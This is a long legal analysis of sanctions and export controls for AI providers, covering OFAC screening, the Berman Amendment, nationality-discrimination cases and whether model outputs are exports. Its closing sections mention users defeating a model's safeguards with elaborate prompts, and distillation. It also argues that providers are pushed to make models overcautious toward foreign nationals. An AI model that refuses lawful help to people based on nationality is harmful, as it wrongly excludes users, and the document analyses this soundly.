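The tool that the guide describes scores matches by name alone, which is why common names cause so many false matches. If 200 of a service's customers have names this close to the listed man's, at least 199 of the matches are false. Families from the same region often share a small stock of names, and one Persian or Arabic name can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, so false matches affect some customers more than others.

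Some commercial tools try to correct for this. *How the Search Algorithm Works*, from the screening company ComplyAdvantage, describes giving a matching name more weight the rarer it is. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* describes an imitation of OFAC's tool that can lower the score when the birth date or country differs, provided the service collected that detail.

Each company also has to choose the match score that triggers human review, and OFAC declines to recommend one. A low threshold flags more innocent customers. Weak matching can also let listed people through. MoneyGram, a money-transfer company, kept processing transactions for blocked people in federal prisons, partly because its fuzzy matching failed. OFAC also faulted Payoneer, a payments company, for its "weak algorithms", according to the commentary *OFAC Lists FAQ 892*.

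### Who reviews a match, and what they need

OFAC (2015) told companies that screening software may flag transactions with no connection to sanctions targets, so human review is critical. It recommended that companies call OFAC before blocking anything, unless the match is exact or they have other information that the customer is a target.

OFAC tells reviewers to compare the names first. If only one of two or more names matches, such as the surname, the match is not valid. Otherwise, the reviewer compares the full list entry with everything the company knows about the customer, and gets more information if much is missing.

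In the Toronto case two names match, so the reviewer has to compare other details. The listed man was born in Tehran on 23 August 1977, and his entry includes an Iranian national identity number. If the customer's passport shows that he was born in Isfahan in 1994, the reviewer can clear him. *OFAC FAQ 5* lets the company proceed once it has reasonably determined that the match is not valid. With only a name and an email address, the reviewer could not tell the two men apart.

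The company can also screen customers by location. It looks up the customer's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, in a database that links addresses to countries, and can then refuse sign-ups and logins from embargoed places. A VPN defeats this check because it can make a user in Tehran appear to be in Frankfurt. Location screening can also block people who don't live in an embargoed place. Slack, for example, treated one login from Iran as proof that someone lived there and closed the accounts of people who had only visited.

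The company records the match, the evidence and the reason for its decision, so an auditor can later check why a reviewer cleared one Mohammed Abbasi and stopped another. Federal rules require the company to keep sanctions records for ten years and to report blocked property to OFAC within ten business days.

### BitGo relied on what users said

BitGo, a cryptocurrency wallet provider in Palo Alto, California, processed 183 transactions between March 2015 and December 2019 for people who appeared to be in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, Sudan or Syria. The transactions totaled $9,127.79, or about $50 each. In December 2020 the company agreed to pay $98,830, nearly eleven times that total, to settle its potential civil liability.

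Until April 2018, individuals could open one of these wallets with only a name and an email address. BitGo then began asking new customers which country they were in, but OFAC (2020) found that it generally did not verify their answers. Throughout, BitGo recorded users' IP addresses for login security. These addresses showed that some users were in sanctioned places, but the company did not use them for sanctions compliance.

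OFAC faulted BitGo for failing to take due care and held that it had reason to know where these users were because it already had the data. The legal maximum penalty was about $53 million, but OFAC judged the case "non-egregious", which lowered the starting penalty to $183,000, or $1,000 per violation. OFAC then gave BitGo credit for its small size, clean record, cooperation and corrective steps. The company had hired a chief compliance officer, begun blocking IP addresses from sanctioned places and screened all its existing users against the SDN List.

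The BitGo case shows that a user's statement about location may not protect an online service whose own logs contradict it. But OFAC objected to where the users were, and did not mention their citizenship in its release. The fixes it credited did not include collecting passports. An AI provider could copy most of them without learning anyone's nationality, though how well a provider can check identity is a separate problem.

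### The Berman Amendment

Congress has largely exempted information from sanctions. The Berman Amendment, passed in 1988 and broadened in 1994, bars the president from regulating or prohibiting, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information and informational materials. This covers material in any format or medium, including publications, films, photographs, artworks and news feeds. An American bookshop can therefore sell a published engineering textbook to a reader in Tehran.

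OFAC reads the exemption more narrowly than its words might suggest. The Iran regulations, as reproduced by FindLaw, exclude three things from it:

- material "not fully created and in existence" at the date of the transaction;
- the "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement" of existing material;
- marketing and business consulting services.

Helping to create new material therefore counts as a service, and a US person may need a licence to provide it to someone in Iran. The regulations do allow prepaid subscriptions to widely circulated magazines, even though the later issues don't exist yet when the reader pays. The exemption also excludes information that export rules restrict, such as the unpublished blade data described in the previous section.

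The writers' organisation PEN America objected to the first two limits, arguing in *First Amendment problems remain in wake of latest OFAC pronouncement* that nothing in the statute supports them. The pronouncement was a letter about editing.

### Could an American journal correct an Iranian's grammar?

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a US professional society that publishes many technical journals. In the summer of 2001, a bank flagged an attempted transaction between IEEE and an institution in Iran. IEEE began negotiating with the Treasury Department over whether the embargo applied to it, and decided to comply in the meantime. According to IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Treasury Department Issues Free Press Ruling* (2004), IEEE had 1,700 members in Iran, and more than 5,000 members signed a petition against its decision. Other scientific bodies, including the American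 Institute of Physics, refused to follow the restrictions.

OFAC ruled on 30 September 2003 that IEEE could publish papers from Iran uncorrected but needed a licence to edit them. According to the ruling, reordering sentences, correcting grammar and replacing "inappropriate words" could all produce an altered or enhanced product, and so count as a prohibited service (quoted in Suber, 2003).

The following March, Berman called this reading "patently absurd" in *Letter from Rep. Berman to Richard Newcomb, Director of OFAC* (Berman, 2004). He argued that his amendment covered editing because editing was part of publishing. He added that the ruling had also threatened a book of poems by Iranian dissidents.

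OFAC relented on 2 April 2004, at least for IEEE. OFAC (2004) accepted that IEEE's copy editing, such as correcting spelling and formatting equations, did not alter the substance of a paper and was necessary to publish it. It accepted peer review because reviewers point out problems and the author decides what to do about them. Reviewers could even suggest a different analysis or corrections to the mathematics, as long as they did not replace the author's work with their own. OFAC would still treat collaboration between an American and an author in a sanctioned country as an export of services if it amounted to "co-authorship or the equivalent".

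Publishers disagreed about how far the letter protected them. A senior official told Physics Today that the ruling was general and would apply to others in a similar position (*US government backs off from imposing restrictions on publishers*). PEN America answered that publishers with different editing methods had no such assurance. Publishers and authors filed two lawsuits, and in December 2004 OFAC issued a general licence for publishing that covers much of the substantive editing and collaboration the April letter had left in doubt. Both lawsuits ended in 2007, favourably for the plaintiffs according to one of them, the university press association AUPresses.

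### General licences for internet communication in Iran

A separate permission covers many online services. OFAC introduced it in 2010 to help Iranians communicate, and at first limited it to free services for personal communication. OFAC added paid services in 2013 and dropped the word "personal" in 2022. The current version, in OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024), authorises services "incident to the exchange of communications over the internet". Its examples include chat, email, social media, collaboration platforms, e-learning and automated translation, along with cloud services that support them. Iran's government may use only services that are publicly available at no cost.

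The examples do not include AI assistants, but *OFAC iran FAQ 338* confirms that the list is open-ended. A model that translates an email for someone in Tehran is easily covered. A person asking a model to design a turbine blade is less obviously exchanging communications, since there is no person at the other end. A provider could argue that "chat" covers both, though most of the other examples involve people contacting each other or accessing material online.

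OFAC has not suspended this licence. In August 2026 it suspended several others for Iran, including those for academic exchanges and for conferences, and it suspended more in September. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) lists neither the internet licence nor the publishing licence.

A provider whose service falls outside the general licences can apply for a specific licence, which covers only the applicant and the activity it names. OFAC (2024) encouraged such applications for work that supports internet freedom in Iran. But since 10 September 2026, its default has been to deny Iran-related applications, except where the law requires otherwise or in circumstances such as a risk to life. On the same day, OFAC announced that an individual would pay $1,427,230 to settle a case over management consulting and advice for an Iranian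 software company.

### Text that a model writes on request

The exemption matters only for people the sanctions cover. The user in Tehran needs an exemption from the Iran sanctions to get help with their own work, but the green-card holder, the Munich student and the Canadian in Toronto normally don't.

Some of the things a model can do with text resemble activities OFAC has already ruled on. The table shows how the Iran rules would apply to five requests from Tehran if the provider is American and none of the information is controlled.

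| Request from Tehran | Nearest comparison | Position under the Berman exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Supply an existing published article | Selling a book or magazine | Exempt |
| Correct the grammar of a finished paper | IEEE's copy editing | Exempt for publication in the US; less certain for a thesis that stays in Iran |
| Point out flaws for the author to fix | IEEE's peer review | Probably the same |
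| Rewrite the paper's analysis | Co-authorship | Outside the exemption on OFAC's reading |
| Write a new explanation of blade cooling | A work made to order | Outside the exemption on OFAC's reading; arguably inside on the statute's wording |

The last row covers most of what people ask of a model. The reply does not exist until the user sends the request, so on its face it is not "fully created and in existence" beforehand. A Justice Department rule on sales of sensitive personal data to certain foreign buyers supports this reading. eCFR's *Information or informational materials* gives the example of a dataset that a US person makes to a buyer's specifications, which the rule excludes from informational materials because it did not exist when the parties made their agreement. The rule also limits the exemption to "expressive material" and excludes technical or functional data. That definition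 governs only the data programme, but if OFAC adopted it, working code and blade dimensions would be unlikely to qualify.

The opposing argument is that Congress protected information in any medium and did not mention when someone created it. A textbook and a model's paragraph may explain blade cooling equally well, so it would be odd if an American company could send only the textbook to Tehran. The magazine exception also shows that OFAC can allow payment for text that nobody has written yet. But magazine subscribers all receive the same issue, while a model follows one reader's instructions and writes for that reader, which is closer to the co-authorship and consulting that OFAC excludes.

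A court could decide either way on whether a model's outputs are informational materials. Harvard Law Review calls it arguable that they are, and notes that Legion Legaltech, which sued over the June 2026 order, made that argument in its complaint. But the order rested on export law, and the Berman Amendment limits only the president's sanctions powers, so winning this argument would not affect export controls under the EAR and the ITAR.

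For ordinary questions from Tehran, a provider therefore has a fairly strong case for answering when the model corrects or translates existing text, and a weaker one when it writes something new. The provider could rely on the internet licence for some new text, at its own risk. The user's citizenship would make no difference in Tehran, but it could in Havana, because the Cuban rules begin with nationality. Those rules do, however, include a general licence for some work on creating and altering informational materials.

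## How people and institutions have misapplied nationality rules

Aerospace companies, a global law firm and the Dutch government have all cited export or sanctions rules to exclude people when those rules did not require it. They could consult lawyers and ask to see a passport or residence card. A model in a chat can usually do neither, so it is likely to make at least the same kinds of mistake.

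### Employers who asked for citizenship

The Immigration and Nationality Act (INA) generally bars US employers from choosing workers by citizenship, immigration status or national origin, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Some employers that handle controlled information assumed that export law imposed such a requirement, and in April 2023 the Justice Department published guidance to correct them. The current version, the U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), states that the ITAR and the EAR contain no hiring rules and do not favour citizens over other US persons, such as green-card holders, refugees and asylees.

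The INA's ban on citizenship discrimination protects almost the same groups, so an employer who gives every US person the same access will seldom break either law. An employer who accepts only citizens breaks the INA and gains nothing under export law, because the other US persons turned away never needed a licence. An engineer on a temporary work visa, however, may need a licence, and this part of the INA generally does not protect her.

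Employers may still check who is a US person, but under the guidance they should check only workers whose jobs involve controlled items, and explain why they are asking. They should also keep this check separate from Form I-9, which every US employer uses to confirm that a new hire is allowed to work. Merging the two takes away workers' choice of which documents to show for the I-9, and many choose ones that do not reveal their citizenship.

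Honda Aircraft, a maker of business jets in North Carolina, got the basic definition wrong. Between August 2015 and December 2016, it published at least 25 job postings open only to US citizens or, in some cases, only to citizens and green-card holders. The latter postings were closer to the law but still excluded refugees and asylees. The company had misunderstood both the ITAR and the EAR, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Immigration-Related Discrimination Claim Against Honda Aircraft Company LLC*. In 2019, it agreed to pay $44,626.

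In 2017 the US arm of the law firm Clifford Chance was filling 36 document-review positions on a client's project. It excluded non-citizens and US citizens who held a second citizenship, and it removed three people from their positions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Immigration-Related Discrimination Claim Against International Law Firm* attributes this to a misreading of the ITAR. The firm paid a $132,000 penalty and agreed to offer the three their lost wages. It may have been confused by the ITAR's rule on multiple citizenships, which applies only to foreign persons and not to US citizens who hold a second citizenship.

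General Motors made a subtler error. It accepted green-card holders but, until at least September 2021, required them to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. For nearly two years it also combined its export check with its I-9 check of work authorization. The green card had already settled the export check, so the passport could not change the result, but requiring one could shut out someone whose passport had lapsed or who had fled the government that issued it. The company agreed to pay $365,000 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department Secures Agreement with General Motors*) without admitting wrongdoing (van der Luit-Drummond, 2023, *General Motors settles DoJ claims of immigration-related bias*).

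These are the government's accounts of cases it chose to pursue, and no court tested them. They cannot show how often employers get the rule wrong, only that specialists can replace a five-part definition with the word "citizen" and that the mistake can go uncorrected for months in a company with a legal department.

### The SpaceX case

In August 2023 the Justice Department accused SpaceX of discouraging refugees and asylees from applying for jobs and refusing to hire them, from at least September 2018 to May 2022. According to the department's *Justice Department Sues SpaceX for Discriminating Against Asylees and Refugees in Hiring*, the company had wrongly claimed in job postings and public statements that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders. The jobs ranged from rocket engineer to barista and dishwasher. The department sought civil penalties and back pay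 for the people SpaceX had rejected or deterred from applying.

SpaceX denied all of it. In its *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2023), part of a countersuit in a Texas federal court, the company said it had hired hundreds of non-citizens, including some who were not US persons and whom it had obtained government permission to employ. In response to the point about baristas, it said that every SpaceX employee has access to controlled technology. It also said that, in its experience, many applicants who describe themselves as refugees or asylees are neither.

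That last claim matters for any system that relies on self-reports. If it is true, SpaceX could not safely take an applicant's word. But a doubtful self-report is a reason to ask for documents, which the department's guidance allows. It does not justify telling genuine refugees in a job posting that the law excludes them.

According to the company's figures, its Texas launch site received about 72,000 applications in the period, about 170 of them from people who identified themselves as refugees or asylees. Across the company, about 1 percent of applications led to a job. At that rate, the 170 applications would have produced one or two hires, so a low number of refugees at the site would prove little without the postings and statements.

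In *Trying To Protect Sensitive Technology, SpaceX Gets Sued Instead*, von Spakovsky and Stimson (2023) argued that SpaceX should win if it had hired equally qualified Americans over other applicants. That defence would cover choosing between two candidates, but not discouraging one of them from applying.

No judge ruled on whether SpaceX had misread export law. The Justice Department had brought its case before one of its own administrative judges, who could make final decisions that the Attorney General could not review. Judge Rolando Olvera halted the case on that constitutional ground in November 2023, according to JURIST's *US federal court blocks DOJ proceedings against SpaceX* (2023). In February 2025, the department moved to drop the case permanently, according to Axios' *DOJ moves to drop discrimination suit against Musk's SpaceX* (2025). SpaceX's countersuit closed on 3 March, according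 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp v. Bell*.

SpaceX did change its job postings, and the engineering ones came to name refugees, asylees and anyone eligible for the necessary State Department authorisation. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, had put the law much more crudely, arguing that SpaceX was barred from hiring foreign nationals, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Wins Order Blocking Anti-Refugee Bias Lawsuit by US* (2023). His own lawyers, however, told the court that it had hired some under licence. The public text used to train a model will contain far more statements like Musk's than passages from the ITAR.

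### Slack and the meaning of an IP address

On 19 December 2018 Slack, a workplace messaging service, updated the system that applied location data for sanctions compliance, and people with ties to Iran began to find their accounts closed. They lived in Finland, Canada and the United States, according to SiliconANGLE's *US sanctions prompt Slack to close accounts* (2018). One woman said she had lost her account for "legally visiting" Cuba many years earlier. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Slack deletes accounts associated with Iran, apologises to those mistakenly blocked* (2018) also describes a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, who was in much the same position as the Munich student in the turbine example. Some people kept their paid workspaces but lost access to free public groups, whose administrators reportedly got no warning.

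9to5Mac reported that a doctoral student in Canada publicly asked where Slack had got information about his ethnicity. In *An apology and an update* (2018), Slack said that it collected no data on nationality or ethnicity and relied mainly on IP addresses.

An IP address shows roughly where a device was at one moment, not where its owner ordinarily lives. Someone who spends a week with relatives in Tehran leaves the same kind of trace as someone who lives there. By closing accounts on this evidence, the company made a lasting judgement about a person from a device's location at one moment. People with family in Iran are the most likely to have such a trace, so the update heavily affected Iranians abroad even though the database did not label anyone as Iranian.

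The National Iranian American Council, an advocacy group, wrote to Slack on 20 December that over-enforcing sanctions causes substantial harm and can be seen as discrimination. Slack replied two days later that it had mistakenly deactivated the accounts of users of Iranian descent outside Iran. It restored most of the accounts but declined to tell reporters how many people it had affected, according to the Associated Press's *Slack* (2018).

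Slack announced that it would keep using IP addresses, but only to block connections from embargoed countries. It would leave the accounts open, so a traveller would regain access on going home. An address in Tehran is a fair reason to refuse a connection from there, but it doesn't give Slack much reason to refuse the same person in Munich a month later. Discarding the IP data would have been a different mistake, as the BitGo case later showed.

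### The Dutch ban on Iranian students

Governments misapply these rules too. In December 2006 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1737, which told states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranian nationals in subjects that could help Iran build nuclear weapons or the missiles to carry them. The Netherlands put this into national law in July 2008. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wijziging Sanctieregeling Iran 2007* (2008) barred Iranian nationals from five nuclear sites or groups of facilities, including the research reactor at Delft and the power station at Borssele. It also barred anyone from giving them specialised training in sensitive fields without an exemption from the education minister. Breaking the rule was a criminal offence.

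The state argued that Iran could acquire dangerous knowledge through its citizens abroad. The ministry conceded in its own notes that Iran's government would not obviously benefit from what refugees or dual Dutch-Iranian nationals learned. It let them apply for exemptions, but they remained under the ban until an official granted one.

The list of fields was also broad. It included mechanical engineering aimed at the development and production of gas turbines or their parts. The rule exempted bachelor's degrees but had no exception for published information, so an Iranian master's student might have needed a minister's permission to hear a lecture drawn entirely from textbooks. US export rules, by contrast, usually do not restrict catalogue courses. The Dutch rule restricted whole areas of teaching, which had much the same effect on the student as classifying the textbooks as secret.

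Twente University of Technology went further than the rule required. It announced that it would ban all Iranian students because it could not make sure that they stayed out of lectures on nuclear technology, according to DutchNews' *Dutch Iranians take action on nuclear ban* (2009). The university could control admissions more easily than attendance at lectures, so it applied the restriction at admissions, and the ban therefore also covered students of unrelated subjects.

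Nasser Kalantar, a nuclear physicist who had worked at the University of Groningen since 1993 and held both passports, was no longer welcome at meetings at nuclear sites such as Petten. Some of his doctoral students had the same problem, according to UKrant's *Kalantar is waiting for the apology*.

A student, a doctoral researcher and a professor, all of Iranian origin, sued the state together with an action group. In the press release *Gerechtshof* (2011), the claimants' side called the rule discriminatory, stigmatising, and neither necessary nor effective. They won in the district court in February 2010 and again on appeal in April 2011. Both courts held that the Netherlands could carry out the resolution without treating Iranians differently, and that the distinction therefore violated the ban on discrimination in human rights treaties.

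In *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2011), a letter to parliament, the Dutch foreign minister argued that the distinction came directly from the resolution, which referred to Iranian nationals. He also wrote that the judgment protected only the people who had sued, and that the government would keep applying the rule to everyone else.

The Supreme Court rejected the state's appeal on 14 December 2012. According to DutchNews' *Ban on Iranian students is discriminatory, says supreme court* (2012), the court found the argument that the state had to distinguish by nationality "unconvincing", because other countries had met their UN obligations without doing so. Univers, the Tilburg University newspaper, reported that the judges relied on the European Convention on Human Rights.

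The court also held that Dutch judges could fully review whether national measures complied with fundamental rights, even when the measures carried out a Security Council resolution. In *The Thin Line Between Deference and Indifference*, Busstra (2014) criticised the court for following two European courts on this point without developing its own reasoning. Busstra worked at the foreign ministry, which had lost the case, but the criticism concerns the judges' reasoning and does not defend the ban.

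The government's next rule is good evidence that the judges were right about necessity. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2013) required people of every nationality, including Dutch students, to get a permit. It also cut the list for universities to six entries, all at Delft, such as reactor physics and re-entry technology, and dropped gas turbines. The minister had to grant a permit unless the risk of the knowledge reaching Iran's weapons programmes was unacceptably high. This version could also stop a non-Iranian who planned to pass the knowledge on, whom the old rule did not cover. The drawback was paperwork for people who had never needed any.

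The EU suspended the restriction from 2015 under the nuclear agreement with Iran, and it returned after the UN sanctions came back in September 2025. The new Dutch version, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2026), still applies regardless of nationality, but it replaces the narrower list with 14 entries, some as broad as "advanced physics" and "advanced mechanical engineering". Bachelor's courses remain exempt. The ban still covers only specialised knowledge that could help Iran's weapons programmes, so a university administrator who worked from the list alone could restrict far more than the rules require.

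### When over-compliance pays

Some of this caution may be a sensible response to the penalties. According to SpaceX's complaint, the ITAR carried civil fines of $1.2 million or more in 2023, while discrimination in hiring could cost between $557 and $4,465 for each person. Under strict liability, a company that honestly believes a false claim of refugee status may still have to pay the export fine.

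Suppose a company cannot tell whether an applicant is really a refugee. Let *p* be the chance that hiring the applicant leads to a $1.2 million export fine, and *q* the chance that refusing leads to the highest discrimination penalty. Counting fines alone, refusal is cheaper when

*p* × 1,200,000 > *q* × 4,465

Even if every wrongful refusal brought a penalty (*q* = 1), refusal would cost less once *p* passed about 1 in 270. In practice, many people who are wrongly refused never complain, which lowers the threshold further. An export violation can also lead to the loss of government contracts, which could ruin a company like SpaceX.

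This is a good argument, but maximum fines exaggerate the gap. BitGo settled its sanctions case for about $540 per transaction, and General Motors paid nearly four times BitGo's total for asking workers for too many documents. The comparison is rough because General Motors is much larger than BitGo and sanctions fines are not ITAR fines. Still, regulators do not always fine companies more for being too lenient than for being too strict.

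The argument also fails to explain several of the cases. Refusing a known green-card holder or a dual US citizen does not reduce export risk. Honda Aircraft and Clifford Chance misread the law, and excluding people gave them no protection. Twente fits the argument better, since it faced a criminal rule and could not practically monitor every lecture hall.

An employer can usually resolve the dilemma by checking a document. Once it has seen valid proof of asylum, *p* falls close to zero and hiring becomes the cheaper choice as well as the lawful one. An online service that knows only an email address cannot do this without changing how people sign up. A wrongful refusal harms the user, but the service faces no INA penalty for it because those penalties apply to employment. An AI provider worried about export fines therefore has a stronger incentive to turn people away than any of these employers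 had, and it could train or instruct its model to be equally cautious.

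## Whether a model's answer counts as an export

When the Munich student asks an American provider's model about turbine blades, three things might count as an export. The first is the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, which let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. The second is access to the model running on the provider's servers. The third is the answer the student receives. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates the three because a legal control on one does not automatically extend to the others.

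### The weights

Weights fit export law most easily, because a person can copy and send them. In January 2025, BIS gave them their own entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a larger set of rules on chips and models. The entry covered the closed weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Closed weights are those a developer keeps private. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

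The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. In June 2026, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that companies had asked BIS whether an older licence requirement for chips still applied, since the Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different section. BIS formally rescinded the rule, including 4E091, on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

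Several accounts give an earlier date. Harvard Law Review dates the rescission by BIS to May 2025, and Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office. The difference has a small legal consequence. According to Harvard Law Review, the government probably could not have used a list entry to justify its June 2026 order against Anthropic, because the rule that created the entry had been rescinded. But the entry, 4E091, was still on the list that month, although BIS had promised not to enforce it and the order relied on other provisions.

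Weights without their own entry can still need a licence in some cases, like other unlisted technology. BIS can also privately notify one company, in an is-informed letter, that it now needs a licence for a stated transaction. Few other entries are relevant, and *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes the existing controls on AI software as narrow and aimed at niche, closed-weight systems. The EAR do not control weights that a developer posts online for anyone to download, because those weights are published.

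A control on weights would hardly affect the four users, because they never receive the weights. It would mainly affect the provider's staff who work with the weights and are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein points out that these staff could include the researchers a provider needs to fix the problems that worry the government.

### Access to a running model

In October 2008 a company asked BIS about grid and cloud computing, in which customers use someone else's computers over the internet. Its customers stored data or ran set programs on data they supplied, and the company could not see what they were running. Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that this service is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. The provider therefore has no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

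BIS added that a provider is supplying technology if it sends unpublished instructions or gives consulting advice on how to use the service. Americans also need a licence for any service that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS did not require the provider to ask about nationality even for missiles, because that restriction covers work in or by the listed countries, not work by their citizens elsewhere. BIS also warned that OFAC might require a licence and that different facts could change its answer.

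Two more opinions followed. In January 2011, according to Nixon Peabody's *Export Controls Alert* (2011), BIS concluded that cloud companies were not making deemed exports when their foreign IT administrators had access to customers' controlled technology. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS found no export of software when people abroad use a program on an American server without downloading it. It added that "there may be export of technology in this context" but did not elaborate.

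A chat model works much like that third case. The user sends text to a server and gets back a result without receiving the program, so access alone would not be an export. But the opinions fit less well once the result contains technical knowledge. The 2009 customer got back the results of running its own data through a program the provider knew nothing about. A model's provider, by contrast, trained the system that writes the reply and may monitor what people ask it. *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (National Law Review, 2014) warned that a cloud company comes under the EAR once it transmits technology to the user.

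The Bureau of Industry and Security's later definition of "release" also favours providers. Its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that a foreign person's "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing. The State Department took the same position for the ITAR that year. According to Steptoe's *Inside DDTC's New Definitions of Export, Re-Export, Retransfer*, this was a notable change, because the department had long treated theoretical access as an export.

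Harvard Law Review applies this reasoning to models and compares them with ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code, which a computer converts into object code that it can run. Giving a foreign person source code inside the United States is a deemed export, but giving them object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same logic, giving someone access to a model should not count as a release just because they might learn something about the model by questioning it.

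The comparison does not cover three of the four users, because the exclusion for object code applies only to deemed exports, which happen inside the United States. Sending object code to Munich, Toronto or Tehran is still an export. For users abroad, the provider has to rely on the cloud opinions, under which the software never leaves the server.

The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' capabilities this way. Someone who can reproduce much of what a model does has arguably obtained its technology without seeing the weights.

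This reply applies more to a laboratory than to a student, because a few questions about cooling channels reveal almost nothing about how the model works. The risk depends on the volume and pattern of use, which a provider can measure without knowing anyone's citizenship. Congress has begun to treat distillation as a separate problem. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill that would have the government issue guidance on countering it.

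Harvard Law Review also describes a plausible defence for Anthropic under the exclusion for published software, because the company had made its models so widely available. This defence seems weaker, since Anthropic had let the public use the models but had never released the software or the weights.

### Renting computing power from abroad

Lawmakers have tried to close the gap in the cloud opinions. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export jurisdiction to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. It was still a bill in June, when Rozenshtein cited it as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use. Later that month two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily. They argued that current controls do not adequately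 address remote access, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

BIS then acted under its existing powers. The November 2026 rule that removed 4E091 also restricts the remote use of advanced chips. It requires a licence to export or transfer the chips when the sender knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in places such as China. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule does not cover chatbots, although its title could easily suggest that it does.

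"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The rule therefore concerns customers who use the equivalent of about 760 such chips, enough to train or run advanced models of their own. The Munich student's question uses a small part of a data centre for a few seconds. The student's Iranian citizenship is also irrelevant, because the rule applies to companies according to where they are headquartered. A Chinese company whose staff send an American model millions of questions is a harder case, because the rule also covers indirect access to computing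 power.

The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule materially narrows the cloud opinions but does not entirely overturn them. Those opinions still apply to an ordinary person's access to a model.

### The answer as controlled information

If a model's answer contains controlled information, the user has received that information, not just access to the model, so the provider can no longer rely on the argument about potential access. The Law Reform Institute, a research group, argues in Just Security that existing export law covers such answers.

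It starts from the premise that the definitions depend on what information is for, not on who produced it. Neither the ITAR's definition of technical data nor the EAR's definition of technology mentions a human author. A drawing of a missile part would be equally useful to a foreign army whether an engineer or a model produced it. Rozenshtein concludes similarly, but more cautiously, that the EAR's definition "arguably" covers some outputs.

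This step of the argument seems sound, but it covers fewer answers than it might appear to. Most of what a model writes about turbine blades explains general principles or falls below the thresholds in entry 9E003. An answer can also mention a controlled object without containing controlled technology. For example, saying that a blade has cooling holes 3.0 millimetres long only describes the product, while the entry covers the know-how required to develop or make it.

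A model's answer may also be wrong. For example, it may invent a precise-looking recipe for an alloy that would melt in the engine. Such a recipe is hardly "necessary" for making a blade, as the EAR's definition requires, since nobody could make one with it. The Institute found that models can produce information that would probably count as controlled, but it did not manufacture anything to check whether the information was accurate. A provider could in theory defend itself by showing that its model was wrong, but it would have to test the answer first, and the defence would fail whenever the model was right.

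An answer does not exist until someone asks for it. Harvard Law Review notes that a ban on all foreign access, imposed because some future answers might be controlled, is again a ban on potential access. So even if the Institute is right about individual answers, its argument justifies withholding those answers but not closing the model to every foreign national.

### Who the exporter would be

Export law makes the exporter responsible for obtaining a licence. Under the EAR, this is the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item. The Institute argues that for a closed model this is most likely the company that developed it, runs it and gave the user access. That company chooses the safeguards and decides who may sign up. The ITAR do not define "exporter", but the Institute reads them the same way. It adds that because civil liability is strict,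 the provider would not automatically escape responsibility if a user tricked the model into answering.

A provider could draw two counterarguments from BIS's own documents. The first comes from 2009, when the agency reasoned that a customer abroad who retrieves data it produced on rented computers receives the main benefit, and that the company renting them out is not the exporter. A provider could argue that the user of a model also receives the main benefit of its answer. But that customer supplied its own data, while any controlled information in the answer to the Munich student's question comes from the provider's system.

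The other counterargument is that a user who tricks a model may be responsible for the release. Under the 2016 rule, a person who causes a release of technology, even to themselves, through a password "or otherwise" needs the same authorisation as someone exporting it to the recipient. BIS explained that when a hacker breaks into a database, the hacker is responsible for the release, not the unwitting victim. Someone who uses elaborate prompts to defeat a model's safeguards looks somewhat like that hacker, so the Institute's view that the foreign user can only be the recipient seems too simple. But the comparison does not protect a provider whose model answers a plain question, and the Institute's tests used only plain questions.

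The Institute's argument mostly leaves aside operators, who complicate the matter further. Suppose the turbine manufacturer loads its unpublished drawings into an assistant built on a provider's model, and the assistant shows them to an employee in Munich. The manufacturer supplied the technology and chose who could use the assistant, so it looks like the exporter, much as cloud customers did in 2009. If the assistant instead produces controlled information that wasn't in the manufacturer's documents, both companies had some control over the release, and it is unclear which of them meets the definition of exporter.

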